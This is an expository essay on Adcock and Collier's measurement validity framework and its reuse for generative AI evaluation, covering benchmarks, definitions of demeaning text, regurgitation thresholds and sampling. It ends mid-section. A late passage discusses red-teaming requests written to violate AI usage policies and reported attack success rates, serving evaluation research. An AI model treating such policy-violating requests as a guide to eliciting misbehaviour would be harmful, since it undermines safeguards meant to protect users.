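# Adcock and Collier's measurement validity framework applied to generative AI evaluation

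## Adcock and Collier's four levels, from concept to score

Measurement validity is the degree to which researchers can interpret their scores in terms of the concept they set out to measure. It is usually harder to establish for a score for "democracy" or "reasoning" than for a count of votes, because people mean different things by those words. In *Measurement Validity*, Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001) organised the problem for political science into four levels, from the broad idea down to the number or category that a case receives. Their cases are mostly countries, and their recurring concept is democracy. Since 2024, Hanna Wallach, Abigail Jacobs and co-authors have used a variant of the framework, with some terms renamed, to argue that evaluations of generative AI often produce numbers before anyone has settled what they measure.

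By 2001 political scientists had several data sets that scored countries on democracy, which they used to study war and political stability, but they did not agree on what they were scoring. Some defined democracy by elections and civil liberties, while others wanted to include social and economic outcomes. Some treated it as a yes-or-no matter and others as a matter of degree. According to the methods guide *Conceptualization and Measurement*, debates since the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 work have been about which attributes make up democracy and how those attributes relate to one another. Two researchers who disagreed about a country's score might therefore have been disagreeing about the country, the scoring rule or the meaning of "democracy", often without saying which.

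The vocabulary for discussing measurement validity was confusing. Adcock and Collier found that scholars had attached 37 different adjectives to the noun "validity", from "a priori" to "trait". Nearly all the existing work was also written for statisticians, although researchers who classify a handful of countries by close reading face the same question of validity whenever they call one a democracy. In their article's subtitle, Adcock and Collier promised a shared standard for both groups.

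### The four levels and the tasks between them

The first level, the background concept, is the whole range of meanings that people attach to an idea. For democracy, that range includes elections, civil liberties, majority rule, the protection of minorities and, for some, economic equality. The second level, the systematized concept, is the specific formulation that a researcher or group adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third level consists of indicators, which are any systematic procedures for scoring or classifying cases, whether a single statistic, a complex index or the rules a qualitative researcher uses to sort countries into types. The fourth level consists of the scores, which may be numbers or categories.

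Researchers move down the four levels through three tasks. In conceptualization, which the AI papers call systematization, they reason from the background concept to a systematized concept in light of the study's goals. Operationalization turns the systematized concept into one or more indicators. Scoring applies the indicators to cases.

Researchers can also move back up the levels. Odd scores may lead a researcher to refine an indicator or build a new one. What the researcher learns from scores and indicators may then prompt either small or extensive changes to the systematized concept, and occasionally a return to the background concept and the theory around it. Adcock and Collier use the word "measurement" only for movement among the lower three levels. This excludes the background concept, and much of their argument depends on that exclusion.

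The first downward step involves the most freedom, although some concepts hardly need it. Everyone systematizes "triangle" in the same way, but a researcher studying democracy has to choose among several meanings. Adcock and Collier warn that this choice has limits, since at any given time a field shares a fairly stable set of plausible meanings, and a researcher who strays outside it risks being dismissed or misunderstood. They are equally wary of scholars who declare what democracy "really" means and call every rival definition mistaken. Researchers need to defend their definition in terms of the purposes of their study, and scholars with other purposes may sensibly choose differently.

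Adcock and Collier also expect a systematized concept to be more than a one-sentence definition. It should specify the concept's parts, how they relate, and how the concept differs from neighbouring ones. Their model is the sociologist Kenneth Bollen's treatment of political democracy. Bollen divided it into political rights and political liberties, examined how the two relate, compared them with the political theorist Robert Dahl's dimensions, and distinguished political democracy from political stability and from social or economic democracy. This work sometimes shows that one concept is really several. Majority rule and minority rights, for example, may be two components of democracy, or they may deserve separate analysis.

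### What makes a score valid

Adcock and Collier define measurement as valid when the scores that an indicator yields "can meaningfully be interpreted in terms of the systematized concept". Validity is thus a property of the scores, the indicator and the concept together. It makes little sense to call an indicator valid on its own, because the same procedure may suit one study's definition but not another's, and an interpretation that holds in one setting may fail in another. Adcock and Collier also treat every such interpretation as a falsifiable claim. A researcher who says that a score of 8 shows a high level of democracy is proposing a hypothesis, and validation is the search for evidence for or against it.

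Scores can contain random or systematic error. Random error makes repeated applications of the same procedure give inconsistent results, which methodologists call a problem of reliability. Systematic error, or bias, pushes scores in a consistent direction. Bollen and the sociologist Pamela Paxton examined eight indicators of democracy from three data sets, estimating how much of the variation in each indicator's scores reflected democracy and how much came from systematic or random error. They found that the indicators Raymond Gastil had compiled favoured countries that were Catholic, had traditional monarchies or were not Marxist-Leninist. This bias would have remained even if Gastil had repeated the exercise and reached identical scores. Averaging over many repetitions reduces only random error.

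Methodologists disagree about whether unreliable scores can be valid. Some accept them as valid if they are correct on average. Others require scores to be free of both random and systematic error, which makes reliability a necessary condition of validity. Adcock and Collier decline to settle this dispute. They focus on the systematic error that arises when researchers have poorly worked out the links between systematized concept, indicator and score.

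### Mexico's 5 out of 10

Suppose an indicator gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidential election and handed over power. Adcock and Collier say that asking whether 5 is right is ambiguous, because the person asking may have either of two complaints in mind.

One complaint is about measurement. Suppose the study defines democracy as a system in which opposition parties have a real chance of winning national office, but its indicator gives most of its points for holding elections on schedule. A critic can accept the definition and still object that the 5 is too generous, since a country can hold regular elections that the ruling party never loses. Better scoring rules would resolve this objection. The other complaint is about the concept. A critic may hold that no country with severe poverty deserves a middling score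 for democracy, whatever its elections are like. This critic rejects the definition, so changing the scoring rules will not help.

Adcock and Collier place only the complaint about measurement within measurement validity, for a practical reason. Judging whether a score is adequate requires a specific meaning to check it against, which the systematized concept provides. The background concept contains competing meanings, and the same score may be adequate under one of them and very poor under another. Two people relying on different meanings could therefore argue about Mexico's 5 indefinitely, even if neither was mistaken about Mexico.

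Adcock and Collier's main example of a dispute that falls outside measurement validity is Schumpeter's procedural definition of democracy. It deliberately excludes substantive policy outcomes, which were central to what Schumpeter called the classical theory. The definition became very influential, and some scholars have since called for one that includes social and economic outcomes. Checking indicators cannot settle this dispute, but some arguments for a definition are still better than others. For instance, a researcher studying whether democracy reduces economic inequality has good reason to leave equality out of the definition of democracy, since otherwise the effect would be part of the definition of the cause.

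Because Adcock and Collier separate the choice of concept from the test of validity, a researcher can define a concept so narrowly that it matches whatever is easy to count, and the resulting scores may then pass as valid. They offer some protection by requiring researchers to justify the definition and stay within the meanings their field recognises. But the test of validity doesn't cover this requirement, so a reader told only that a measure "has been validated" will not know whether anyone justified the definition.

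The line between the two kinds of complaint is not always sharp. In several Central and South American countries, civilians came to power through free or relatively free elections, yet the military kept "reserved domains" over which the elected government had little authority. Procedural definitions did not mention this possibility, so measures based on them could give such countries high scores. Although the indicators matched the definition as written, scholars found it implausible to call these countries democratic, and some added the requirement that the elected government have, to a reasonable degree, the power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it expresses the idea of procedural democracy more fully and does not challenge it. The amendment won wide acceptance within the procedural tradition, although scholars went on arguing about how to score particular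 countries. Scholars drew on the background concept when they judged the cases that prompted the amendment, so the top level does have a role in validation, though a limited one.

### Three types of validation

Psychologists once recognised three kinds of validity (content, criterion and construct), and researchers too often treated any one of them as sufficient. By the 1990s, specialists in testing had largely accepted a single overall validity, for which different procedures supply different evidence. Adcock and Collier adopt this view and describe three types of validation, none of which establishes validity on its own.

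**Content validation** checks whether an indicator omits elements of the systematized concept or includes elements that do not belong to it. Paxton (2000) accepted the definitions of democracy offered by several prominent scholars, including Bollen and Samuel Huntington. These definitions all in effect included universal suffrage, but the scholars' indicators considered only whether men could vote, so the indicators failed by the scholars' own definitions. Paxton then built an indicator that included women's suffrage, and it produced substantially different findings. Her conceptual criticism would have held without the new indicator, but comparing the scores showed that the omission mattered in practice.

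An indicator can pass this check and still produce bad scores if the people who code the cases make errors. Each added component also takes time and money, so at some point a researcher has to stop adding them.

**Convergent and discriminant validation** compares scores from different indicators. Indicators of the same systematized concept should agree with one another, and agree less with indicators of a different concept. In 1980, Bollen used discriminant validation to examine voter turnout. He argued on conceptual grounds that turnout belongs to political participation, which he distinguished from political democracy. The data supported his argument, since turnout correlated only weakly with other proposed indicators of democracy.

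High correlations are harder to interpret, since two indicators may agree because they share a bias or because both track some third thing. If a researcher designs a new indicator to cover an aspect of democracy that older ones overlooked, a very high correlation with the older ones suggests that the new one adds nothing. Adcock and Collier therefore want researchers to say in advance why they expect two measures to converge. They also resist basing a concept's definition on correlations. Bollen's indicators of political liberties and of democratic rule did not separate into two dimensions in the data, so he combined them into one overall measure but kept the conceptual distinction. Adcock and Collier defend that decision.

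**Nomological validation** tests whether a causal hypothesis that researchers already consider well established still holds when they use the new indicator. Adcock and Collier's slogan for it is "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure". Their quantitative example comes from the political scientist Zachary Elkins, who compared a dichotomous measure, which sorts countries into democracies and non-democracies, with graded measures, which place them on a scale. The two kinds correlate strongly, so convergent validation gives little reason to prefer either. Elkins then tested the democratic peace hypothesis, which holds that democracies are generally about as prone to conflict as other states but do not fight each other. He found strong support for it with a graded measure but no statistically significant support with the dichotomous measure. If we accept the hypothesis, the graded measure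 is better.

Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, had already drawn on work by Elkins to make a related point about political stability. A single cut-off between democracy and non-democracy can hide a relationship with stability that appears at a different cut-off. Two measures of democracy can therefore agree closely overall and still lead to different conclusions about its effects.

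One objection is that this is circular, because a researcher who chooses a measure by assuming that democracies don't fight each other cannot then use the measure to show that they don't. Adcock and Collier accept this and reply that later tests must involve different hypotheses. That removes the circularity, but the evidence for the measure still depends on the hypothesis that was assumed. Someone who doubts the democratic peace can take Elkins's results as a sign that the hypothesis is fragile, rather than that the dichotomy is a poor measure. Adcock and Collier respond that causal claims are no less secure than claims about measurement, since both are open to revision. They borrow the psychologist Donald Campbell's image of sailors who repair a rotting ship at sea and must trust most of the planks while they replace one. They also point out that a tentative hypothesis can help a researcher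 choose between two indicators even when it is too weak to justify rejecting either outright. This seems right, but it requires a broadly accepted hypothesis, and they concede that many areas of political science have none.

### The interpretivist criticism and Adcock's reply

All of this assumes that the researcher decides what the concept means. Interpretive social scientists, who study how people understand their own actions and institutions, have objected to that assumption. In *Concept Formation in Political Science*, Mark Bevir and Asaf Kedar (2008) criticised how Collier and Giovanni Sartori, an older and stricter theorist of concepts, approached the subject. They argued that both relied on a "naturalism" that assumes no essential difference between studying human life and studying nature. They said this approach treats concepts as things and assumes fixed essences, although social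 life is contingent. They found Collier more flexible than Sartori but thought heTheir criticism still applied to him. They specifically criticised the 1999 article on choosing definitions for neglecting the fact that the people under study have their own accounts of themselves.

In his guide *Elucidating Social Science Concepts* (2016), Frederic Charles Schaffer contrasts "interpretive elucidation" with "positivist reconstruction" and places both of Adcock and Collier's articles, including the 2001 one, in the second category. He argues that this approach is one-sided because it favours the meanings that matter to the researcher and ignores those that matter to the people concerned. In the Mexican case, a researcher could follow the four levels faithfully without finding out what Mexicans meant by democracy.

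Adcock has since answered these critics in "Conceptual choices, measurement validity, and dubious dualisms", a chapter of David Collier and Zachary Elkins's *Working with Concepts* (2026). The book is open access from Cambridge University Press and also reprints the 2001 article. Adcock objects in part to Schaffer's label "positivist". None of the scholars Schaffer calls positivist use the word for themselves, and the category groups Adcock and Collier's pragmatic view of concepts with that of Gary Goertz, who holds that concepts should represent reality as accurately as possible. Adcock, who once studied chemistry, also doubts that the natural sciences share a single model for social scientists to accept or reject. He adds that the 1999 article briefly acknowledged that an analyst's treatment of democracy may need to reflect the viewpoint of the people under study.

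Adcock now thinks the word "qualitative" hid a difference between the two articles. It included interpretive research in 1999, but in practice covered only research that compares or traces cases in 2001. Interpretive scholars care a great deal about concepts but do not generally see themselves as measuring anything, and Adcock concludes that measurement validity does not extend to their work. He wishes he and Collier had said so in the 2001 article, and suggests that its subtitle should have referred to "a shared standard for variation- and case-based research", meaning work built on variables and work built on cases.

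The concession settles which researchers the standard applies to. It does less to answer Schaffer's complaint about those who do measure, since they can still adopt a definition that the people under study would not recognise and measure it validly. Adcock still defends the core claim of both articles, that scholars should distinguish the contested background concept from the one they systematize and justify their choice by the goals and context of their research. On that view, the objection to such a definition is conceptual, and the critic has to raise it at the top of the framework, before scoring begins.

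## Defining the concept: the step AI evaluations are said to skip

AI researchers came to this framework through work on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that many harms from biased systems come from a mismatch between a "construct", the abstract thing the developers want to measure, and its "operationalization", the procedure they use to measure it. One example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Some US health-care models likewise used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs, although Black patients with poorer access to care had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs.

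Fairness is a contested construct. Jacobs and Wallach argued that mathematical definitions of fairness expressed different understandings of it, though computer scientists had been comparing them as rival formulas for the same thing. They concluded that the dispute was about values and that conducting it in mathematics shut out the people the systems affect. Their distinction between formulas and understandings resembles the one between the two complaints about Mexico's score, but it has only two levels.

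*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, a 2024 workshop paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues, brought the four levels to generative AI evaluation. Their longer version, *Position* (2025), presented the full argument at the machine-learning conference ICML.

### What the AI version changed

Most of the changes are to names:

| Adcock and Collier | Wallach and colleagues |
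|---|---|
| Background concept | Background concept |
| Conceptualization | Systematization |
| Systematized concept | Systematized concept, including indicator variables and the rule for combining them |
| Operationalization | Operationalization |
| Indicators | Measurement instruments |
| Scoring of cases | Application |
| Scores | Measurements |

The third row contains a substantive change. Wallach and colleagues point out that Adcock and Collier use "indicator" both for a variable that captures something observable and for the procedure that gives the variable its value. The AI version separates the two, moving the variable up into the systematized concept and keeping the procedure as part of the measurement instrument.

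Some scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage but checked only whether men could vote. Adcock and Collier treated this as a fault in the indicators. The AI version of their framework would have required the scholars to list their variables as part of the definition, so a reader could have noticed that women were missing before anyone scored a country. The systematized concept therefore has to specify more, and more disagreements count as conceptual. The AI version also applies tests of validity to the definition itself, whereas Adcock and Collier kept evaluation of the definition outside measurement validity. In 2024, Wallach and colleagues wrote that Adcock and Collier's ideas "remain unchanged" in their version. A year later, they called the ideas "very similar", which is more accurate.

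### The argument

The position paper's argument has four premises:

1. People use evaluations to decide whether to deploy or redesign an AI system, and for this they need information about its capabilities, behaviours and impacts, often in the form of scores.
2. Many of the concepts behind these scores are abstract, and people disagree about what they mean.
3. Social scientists have measured concepts of this kind for over fifty years, and measurement theory offers a way to separate the definition from the instrument.
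4. Machine-learning researchers often appear to go directly from the background concept to the instrument, so it is hard to know what their scores mean.

Wallach and colleagues conclude that machine-learning researchers should learn from how social scientists measure, but they do not recommend giving AI systems the tests that social scientists designed for people.

The third premise is weaker than it sounds. Adcock and Collier wrote in 2001 that political scientists had paid "surprisingly little attention" to measurement validity, and decades of practice had not brought agreement on how to score democracy. Social scientists can, however, offer a way to find out what a disagreement is about. In the 2024 paper, Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with hate speech, which one can define as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. The same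 system could do well under the first definition and badly under the second. If its evaluators publish only a classifier, a policymaker or a member of an affected group has to work out from it which definition they chose.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, a claim about what researchers do in practice. To test it, we need to know what a finished definition would look like.

### Demeaning text, from a broad idea to a count

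Suppose we want to know how much of a system's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every understanding of "demeaning". Wallach and colleagues first choose groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use an earlier definition by Su Lin Blodgett, which covers text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Careful readers could still disagree about whether a given sentence qualifies, so the definition needs more detail.

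That detail comes from Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, treats an utterance as something a speaker does. "Can you pass the salt?" is a sequence of words, makes a request, and may result in someone passing the salt. Corvi and colleagues apply the same distinctions to AI outputs, classifying demeaning as an act that the text performs, like the request, and the resulting harm as an effect in the world, like the passing of the salt.

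They define a demeaning act as one that disempowers a social group, or a person as a member of it, by presenting the group as different from others and often implying that its members are all alike. Stereotyping also presents a group this way, but it treats some characteristic as a mark of genuine membership. Saying that gay men are not very masculine is stereotyping, saying that bisexual people are "messed up" is demeaning, and denying that bisexuality exists is a third type, erasure.

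They then divide each type into patterns that a reader could look for in a text. Some demeaning patterns stigmatize a group, for instance by associating it with disease or immorality. Others mark it as alien, reduce it to a single trait, or dehumanize it. The dehumanizing patterns include equating a group with animals, babies, diseases or objects, attributing their characteristics to it, and calling for people to treat it that way.

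To finish the systematized concept, Wallach and colleagues define an indicator variable for each pattern: the number of times it occurs in an output. If c₁(o) is the count for the first pattern in output o, and there are n patterns, the extent of demeaning text in that output is

D(o) = c₁(o) + c₂(o) + … + cₙ(o).

An output that compares a group to animals twice and to a disease once scores 3. For a set of outputs, the evaluators add up the scores. They have now said what they will count and how they will combine the counts, but they have not yet chosen an annotator or trained a classifier.

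A reader can object to several of these choices. The sum gives every pattern equal weight, so three mild insults outscore one call for violence. Longer outputs have more room for repetition, and larger samples produce larger totals. The 2024 version of the example used yes-or-no labels for each pattern, so it would have given one positive label to an output that repeated an insult five times, which the 2025 version counts as five.

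The new definition also leaves out readers' reactions. Blodgett's wording referred to people's sense of security and dignity, which depends partly on those reactions, but the counts cover only what is in the text. An evaluator cannot learn from them whether users feel demeaned. Corvi and colleagues treat their taxonomy as complementary to one by Chien and Danks, who argue that representational harms are the effects on people's psychological states. Corvi and colleagues also restrict their framework to language and expect that some groups or hierarchies will require additional patterns.

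### Stereotypes and mathematics

Wallach and colleagues name StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs as benchmarks whose makers appear to have gone straight to building the measurement instrument. Both test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative, and on both, an ideal model would prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. Their makers gave high-level definitions of a stereotype but left crowdworkers to decide questions such as whether a true generalization about a group counts as one.

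The evidence comes from *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), in which Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues looked for any clearly stated conception of stereotyping, without requiring that it match one of their own. The title refers to a StereoSet test, filed under race, that begins with a misspelled sentence about liking Norwegian salmon. The model must then choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and drama performances and one who stars on the football team. A CrowS-Pairs test compares betting on a Scottish horse with betting on an American one. Another StereoSet test contrasts a caring mother with a mean one. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the more harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers. StereoSet cannot detect this belief because its tests vary the attribute and keep the group fixed.

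Four of the researchers labelled random samples of 100 tests from each dataset. They judged that only 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence tests, none of its next-sentence tests and 3% of the CrowS-Pairs tests were free of faults. Ignoring spelling, grammar and other basic consistency problems raises these shares only to 10%, 9% and 7%, so most of the faulty tests had problems of other kinds.

These figures support a modified version of the charge, that the makers started a definition but did not finish it. They do not show that the unfinished definition caused all the faults. Blodgett and colleagues also examined WinoBias and Winogender, two benchmarks limited to gender stereotypes about occupations, and found that between 22% and 58% of their tests had no faults. The narrower concept may have helped, but researchers wrote those tests themselves, so we cannot separate the effect of the definition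 from that of the writers. Wallach also co-authored the audit, though readers can judge its examples for themselves.

The charge is harder to make against mathematics benchmarks. AI systems have since proved major open conjectures, so there is no longer any doubt that they can do mathematics, but it can still be unclear what a particular score means. The paper introducing MATH, a set of problems, gives its target as problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Some benchmarks score final answers and others score the steps. Wallach and colleagues concede that most descriptions of these benchmarks contain some light systematization, but they find it incomplete and mixed up with the choice of problems. They also cite research in which scores rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data,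 which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

Whether GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, is a valid measure depends on how the concept being measured is defined. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmark practice in *Measuring what Matters* and judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They were less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, which the benchmark does not measure separately. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals were in some models' training data.

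### What 445 benchmark papers defined

The rest of that review tests the fourth premise more broadly. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. Screening with a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and coded the final 445. Each paper had one main reviewer. When a second person reviewed 46 of them, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

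Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 52.2% of those definitions widely agreed and 47.8% contested. So about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition, 37% gave a contested one and 22% gave none. Bean and colleagues later describe the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, but it is a share of the papers that gave definitions.

Nearly four in five of these papers define their concept, so they cannot be charged with offering no definition at all. But a definition may be a single sentence, which falls well short of a systematized concept with variables and a rule for combining them. The review did not count how many papers had a systematized concept. A contested definition can still be a good one. Scholars still contest Schumpeter's definition of democracy, but a researcher can adopt it, defend it and use it to measure democracy well.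 The 47.8% figure for contested definitions shows how often benchmark makers had a real choice to make, but not how well they explained it.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- define the phenomenon;
- measure only that phenomenon;
- use a representative set of tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for the possibility that models have trained on the test questions;
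- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the benchmark's validity.

The first asks for a precise definition of the concept, a statement of what it excludes and separate measurement of any parts. Where there is no consensus, it also suggests saying what the concept is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations more or less work and everyone uses them. They reply that "more or less" is no longer good enough now that people use generative AI systems in so many settings, and that without a common process it is hard to tell when two scores are comparable. The objection still has some force if a developer is only comparing two versions of one model on a fixed test, but it loses that force if the developer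 also claims that the better version "reasons".

Another objection is that AI evaluation isn't social science. The reply is that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so measuring them is a new kind of social science. That works for demeaning text but is less convincing for a technical property. The paper's own example of regurgitation, where a system reproduces its training data, provides a better answer. Regurgitation needs a definition whether or not measuring it counts as social science. An evaluator has to decide whether 30 matching tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough or 50 are needed, whether a translation counts, and whether to include text that only a determined attacker could extract. Those choices affect what the score can show about copyright and privacy.

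The objection that the framework takes too much work is the hardest to dismiss, because Wallach and colleagues don't estimate how long it will take to define a concept. They say that evaluators can use the framework without hiring social scientists, though they recommend consulting some when the stakes are high. They agree that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work, but say that any other reform would too. They also note that computer scientists have gained from similar separations, as when IBM's engineers separated the logical design of the System/360 computer from its physical construction.

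In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could reduce the work of systematizing a concept. They write a systematized concept as a set of patterns, each with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a target group and expresses hate toward it. Its slots are "target group" and "hate expression", and the second can take values such as slurs, negative stereotypes and dehumanization. They also define each pattern's key terms and give the theories behind it.

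The researchers produced three versions for each of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. A single prompt to OpenAI's o3 model produced one. A team of AI agents produced another by reviewing literature, simulating a discussion among experts, and drafting and criticising the result. For the third, the researchers translated an existing academic paper into the same format. Two experts, both co-authors of the study, took one concept each and spent about 15 hours on it. They scored the versions from 1 to 5, with 5 the best:

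| Concept and quality | Agent team | Single prompt | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: ease of operationalization | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: granularity | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: ease of operationalization | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: granularity | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each score is one person's judgement. The low marks for the published papers partly reflect the translation, since the papers were not written for this format. Still, all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric received the lowest possible score for clarity, which is the main purpose of a definition. The AI versions were often inconsistent. One defined target groups by a list of protected characteristics, then omitted some of them from the permitted values and added migration status. Another reduced emotional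 support to a search for phrases such as "here for you", which is easy to apply but misses most of what people mean by support.

Agarwal and colleagues present the AI versions as starting points for people to revise, which seems fair. But they did not test whether these drafts make the work easier for practitioners, or whether better definitions lead to better annotation. The second question matters even when no AI is involved, because the case for spending time on definitions depends on the answer being yes.

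They also measured how well annotations made with one version of a concept predict annotations made with another, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over base rates and 1 means perfect prediction. The results ranged from 0.12 to 0.51, so annotations of the same concept differed considerably between versions, and someone still has to choose which version to use.

### Who chooses the definition

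Wallach and colleagues hope that separating definitions from instruments will let users, policymakers and members of marginalized communities help choose the definitions. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, doubt that the people with power over benchmarks will allow this. They use Wallach and colleagues' framework to explain why many benchmarks lack validity, with mathematical ability as an example. A software engineer may want to know whether a model is accurate enough for an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. Branford and Kraft are mainly concerned with whose purpose becomes the standard.

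Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described several forms of oppression that can arise without anyone intending harm. One is powerlessness, which includes taking part in a practice without authority over its terms. Researchers can publish their own benchmarks, but a few well-funded institutions produce most of the influential ones, and careers depend on doing well on those. Another is cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's perspective passes for the neutral one. Branford and Kraft give the example of Perspective API, an automated tool for scoring toxic language that became the standard in much research despite its known limitations and biases. They also cite Kraft and others, who analyzed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found several weighted toward men and Western locations.

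Branford and Kraft's argument implies that publishing a definition does not by itself widen participation. A company could publish a complete systematized concept of demeaning text without consulting any of the groups it names. Outsiders could then see exactly what they objected to but would have no power to change it. Branford and Kraft also warn that companies may invite marginalized communities to take part only as far as their views fit the existing metrics. They want regulators to provide venues where people can contest evaluations, and evaluators to treat each evaluation as local and temporary.

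They overstate the case against existing benchmarks. Part of their evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless" is the high share of missing or contested definitions in Bean and colleagues' review, but a contested definition can still support a good measure. Their remedy would also make scores hard to compare, because the scores would be based on different local definitions, and comparison is one of the main reasons people build benchmarks. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards and want people with conflicting perspectives to test those standards. A simulated panel like the one in the AI-assisted study would not be enough for that. Agarwal and colleagues themselves say that it cannot replace real experts or the communities concerned.

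## From definition to scores: instruments, samples and judges

The definition of demeaning text lists the patterns to count and gives a rule for adding up the counts, but someone still has to find the patterns. Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds of human annotator. Sociolinguists have practice identifying linguistic patterns, members of the groups concerned may notice things that outsiders miss, and crowdworkers usually cost the least but may need more training.

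The evaluators then write guidelines for their annotators. At a minimum, these describe the concept, list the social groups and define each pattern with examples and counterexamples. They also explain how a pattern might look in different contexts. The evaluators also have to set up a workflow, train the annotators and run pilot studies to find where people disagree or misread the instructions. They can reuse an existing instrument if they can show it is valid enough for the new purpose.

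The definition does not specify how to combine annotators' counts when they disagree. If three annotators find 0, 0 and 3 dehumanizing comparisons in the same output, the mean is 1 and the median is 0. If the annotator who found three is the only one who belongs to the group in question, taking the median discards the best-informed reading. The method of combining counts is part of the instrument, and it can change the score as much as the choice of patterns does.

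Writing annotation guidelines also exposes gaps in the definition. For example, an output might quote an insult to condemn it. Corvi and colleagues treat demeaning as an act that a text performs, which suggests that the quotation shouldn't count, but an annotator with only a list of patterns might count it. If whoever writes the guidelines settles this alone, part of the definition ends up in a document that few outsiders will read, so it would be better to amend the definition. Wallach and colleagues expect this kind of back-and-forth, and note that cost and feasibility may also lead evaluators to revise the concept.

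### Thirty tokens or fifty?

The definition and the instrument are harder to tell apart for regurgitation. Wallach and colleagues do not say whether the choice between 30 and 50 matching tokens belongs in the definition or the instrument. The answer depends on what the number is used for.

Evaluators might define regurgitation as reproducing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training data. The threshold is then part of the definition, so a 40-token match is not regurgitation, and anyone who thinks it should be is disputing the concept. Alternatively, they might define regurgitation as reproducing a passage that the system could hardly have produced without memorising it. The 50-token threshold is then a rule for detecting such passages, and it can be wrong. A system that counts from 1 to 100 will match more than 50 tokens of training data without having memorised any particular document.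 The rule would also miss a memorised line of distinctive verse, which may be shorter than 30 tokens.

The AI version of the framework favours putting the number in the definition, because evaluators are supposed to specify exactly what they will count before they build anything. Copyright holders and privacy lawyers can then see the threshold and object to it. But if the evaluators chose 50 because their search software handles 50-token passages well, the instrument has in effect determined the definition. They can reduce this problem by reporting results at both thresholds, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so comparisons between systems need a common unit, such as characters.

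Other difficulties clearly concern the instrument. If the developer won't release the training data, evaluators have to search a substitute collection of text, and finding no match may only mean that the substitute lacks the passage.

Evaluators could use the same instrument whether they count regurgitation in any use of the system or only what an attacker could extract, but they would need to apply it to different outputs.

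### Whose use of the system?

Political scientists who score democracy usually start with a list of countries, but AI evaluators have no such list because a system's outputs don't exist until someone prompts it. Wallach and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a population (the outputs that the score is supposed to describe) and a sampling design (the procedure for selecting outputs from that population). They note that the four levels traditionally include neither, since social scientists often measure a concept in a data set they already have.

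For demeaning text, the population might be the outputs of typical use or of adversarial use, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Evaluators need outputs from typical use to find out whether an ordinary user is more likely to encounter demeaning text or stereotyping, but they may learn more from adversarial use if they want to build tools that prevent demeaning text.

The two scores can differ greatly and both be right. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs come from adversarial use, that 20% of these are demeaning, and that 0.1% of the rest are. The overall rate is then

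0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003,

or about 3 demeaning outputs in every 1,000. An evaluator who tested only adversarial prompts would report 200 in every 1,000. That figure would mislead someone asking what most users see, and the figure of 3 would mislead someone asking how well the system resists abuse.

If a system is already in use, evaluators can sample its outputs at random from a given period, provided that people use it in much the same way at other times. A system that nobody has used yet is harder to sample. Evaluators cannot simply replay prompts from another system's users, because each prompt in a conversation depends partly on the system's previous reply. They can simulate users instead, but must then show that the simulated conversations resemble real ones.

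A sample can also miss its population because the prompts are badly chosen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine red teaming, in which testers try to elicit behaviour that a system should avoid. They reviewed 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of 31% to 52% for the requests as written, depending on the model, so at least some of the apparently unsafe behaviour was help with harmless questions.

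### One score in different settings

Adcock and Collier faced a similar problem, because the same score can mean different things in different countries or historical periods. They describe three ways to change the measurement so that scores become comparable.

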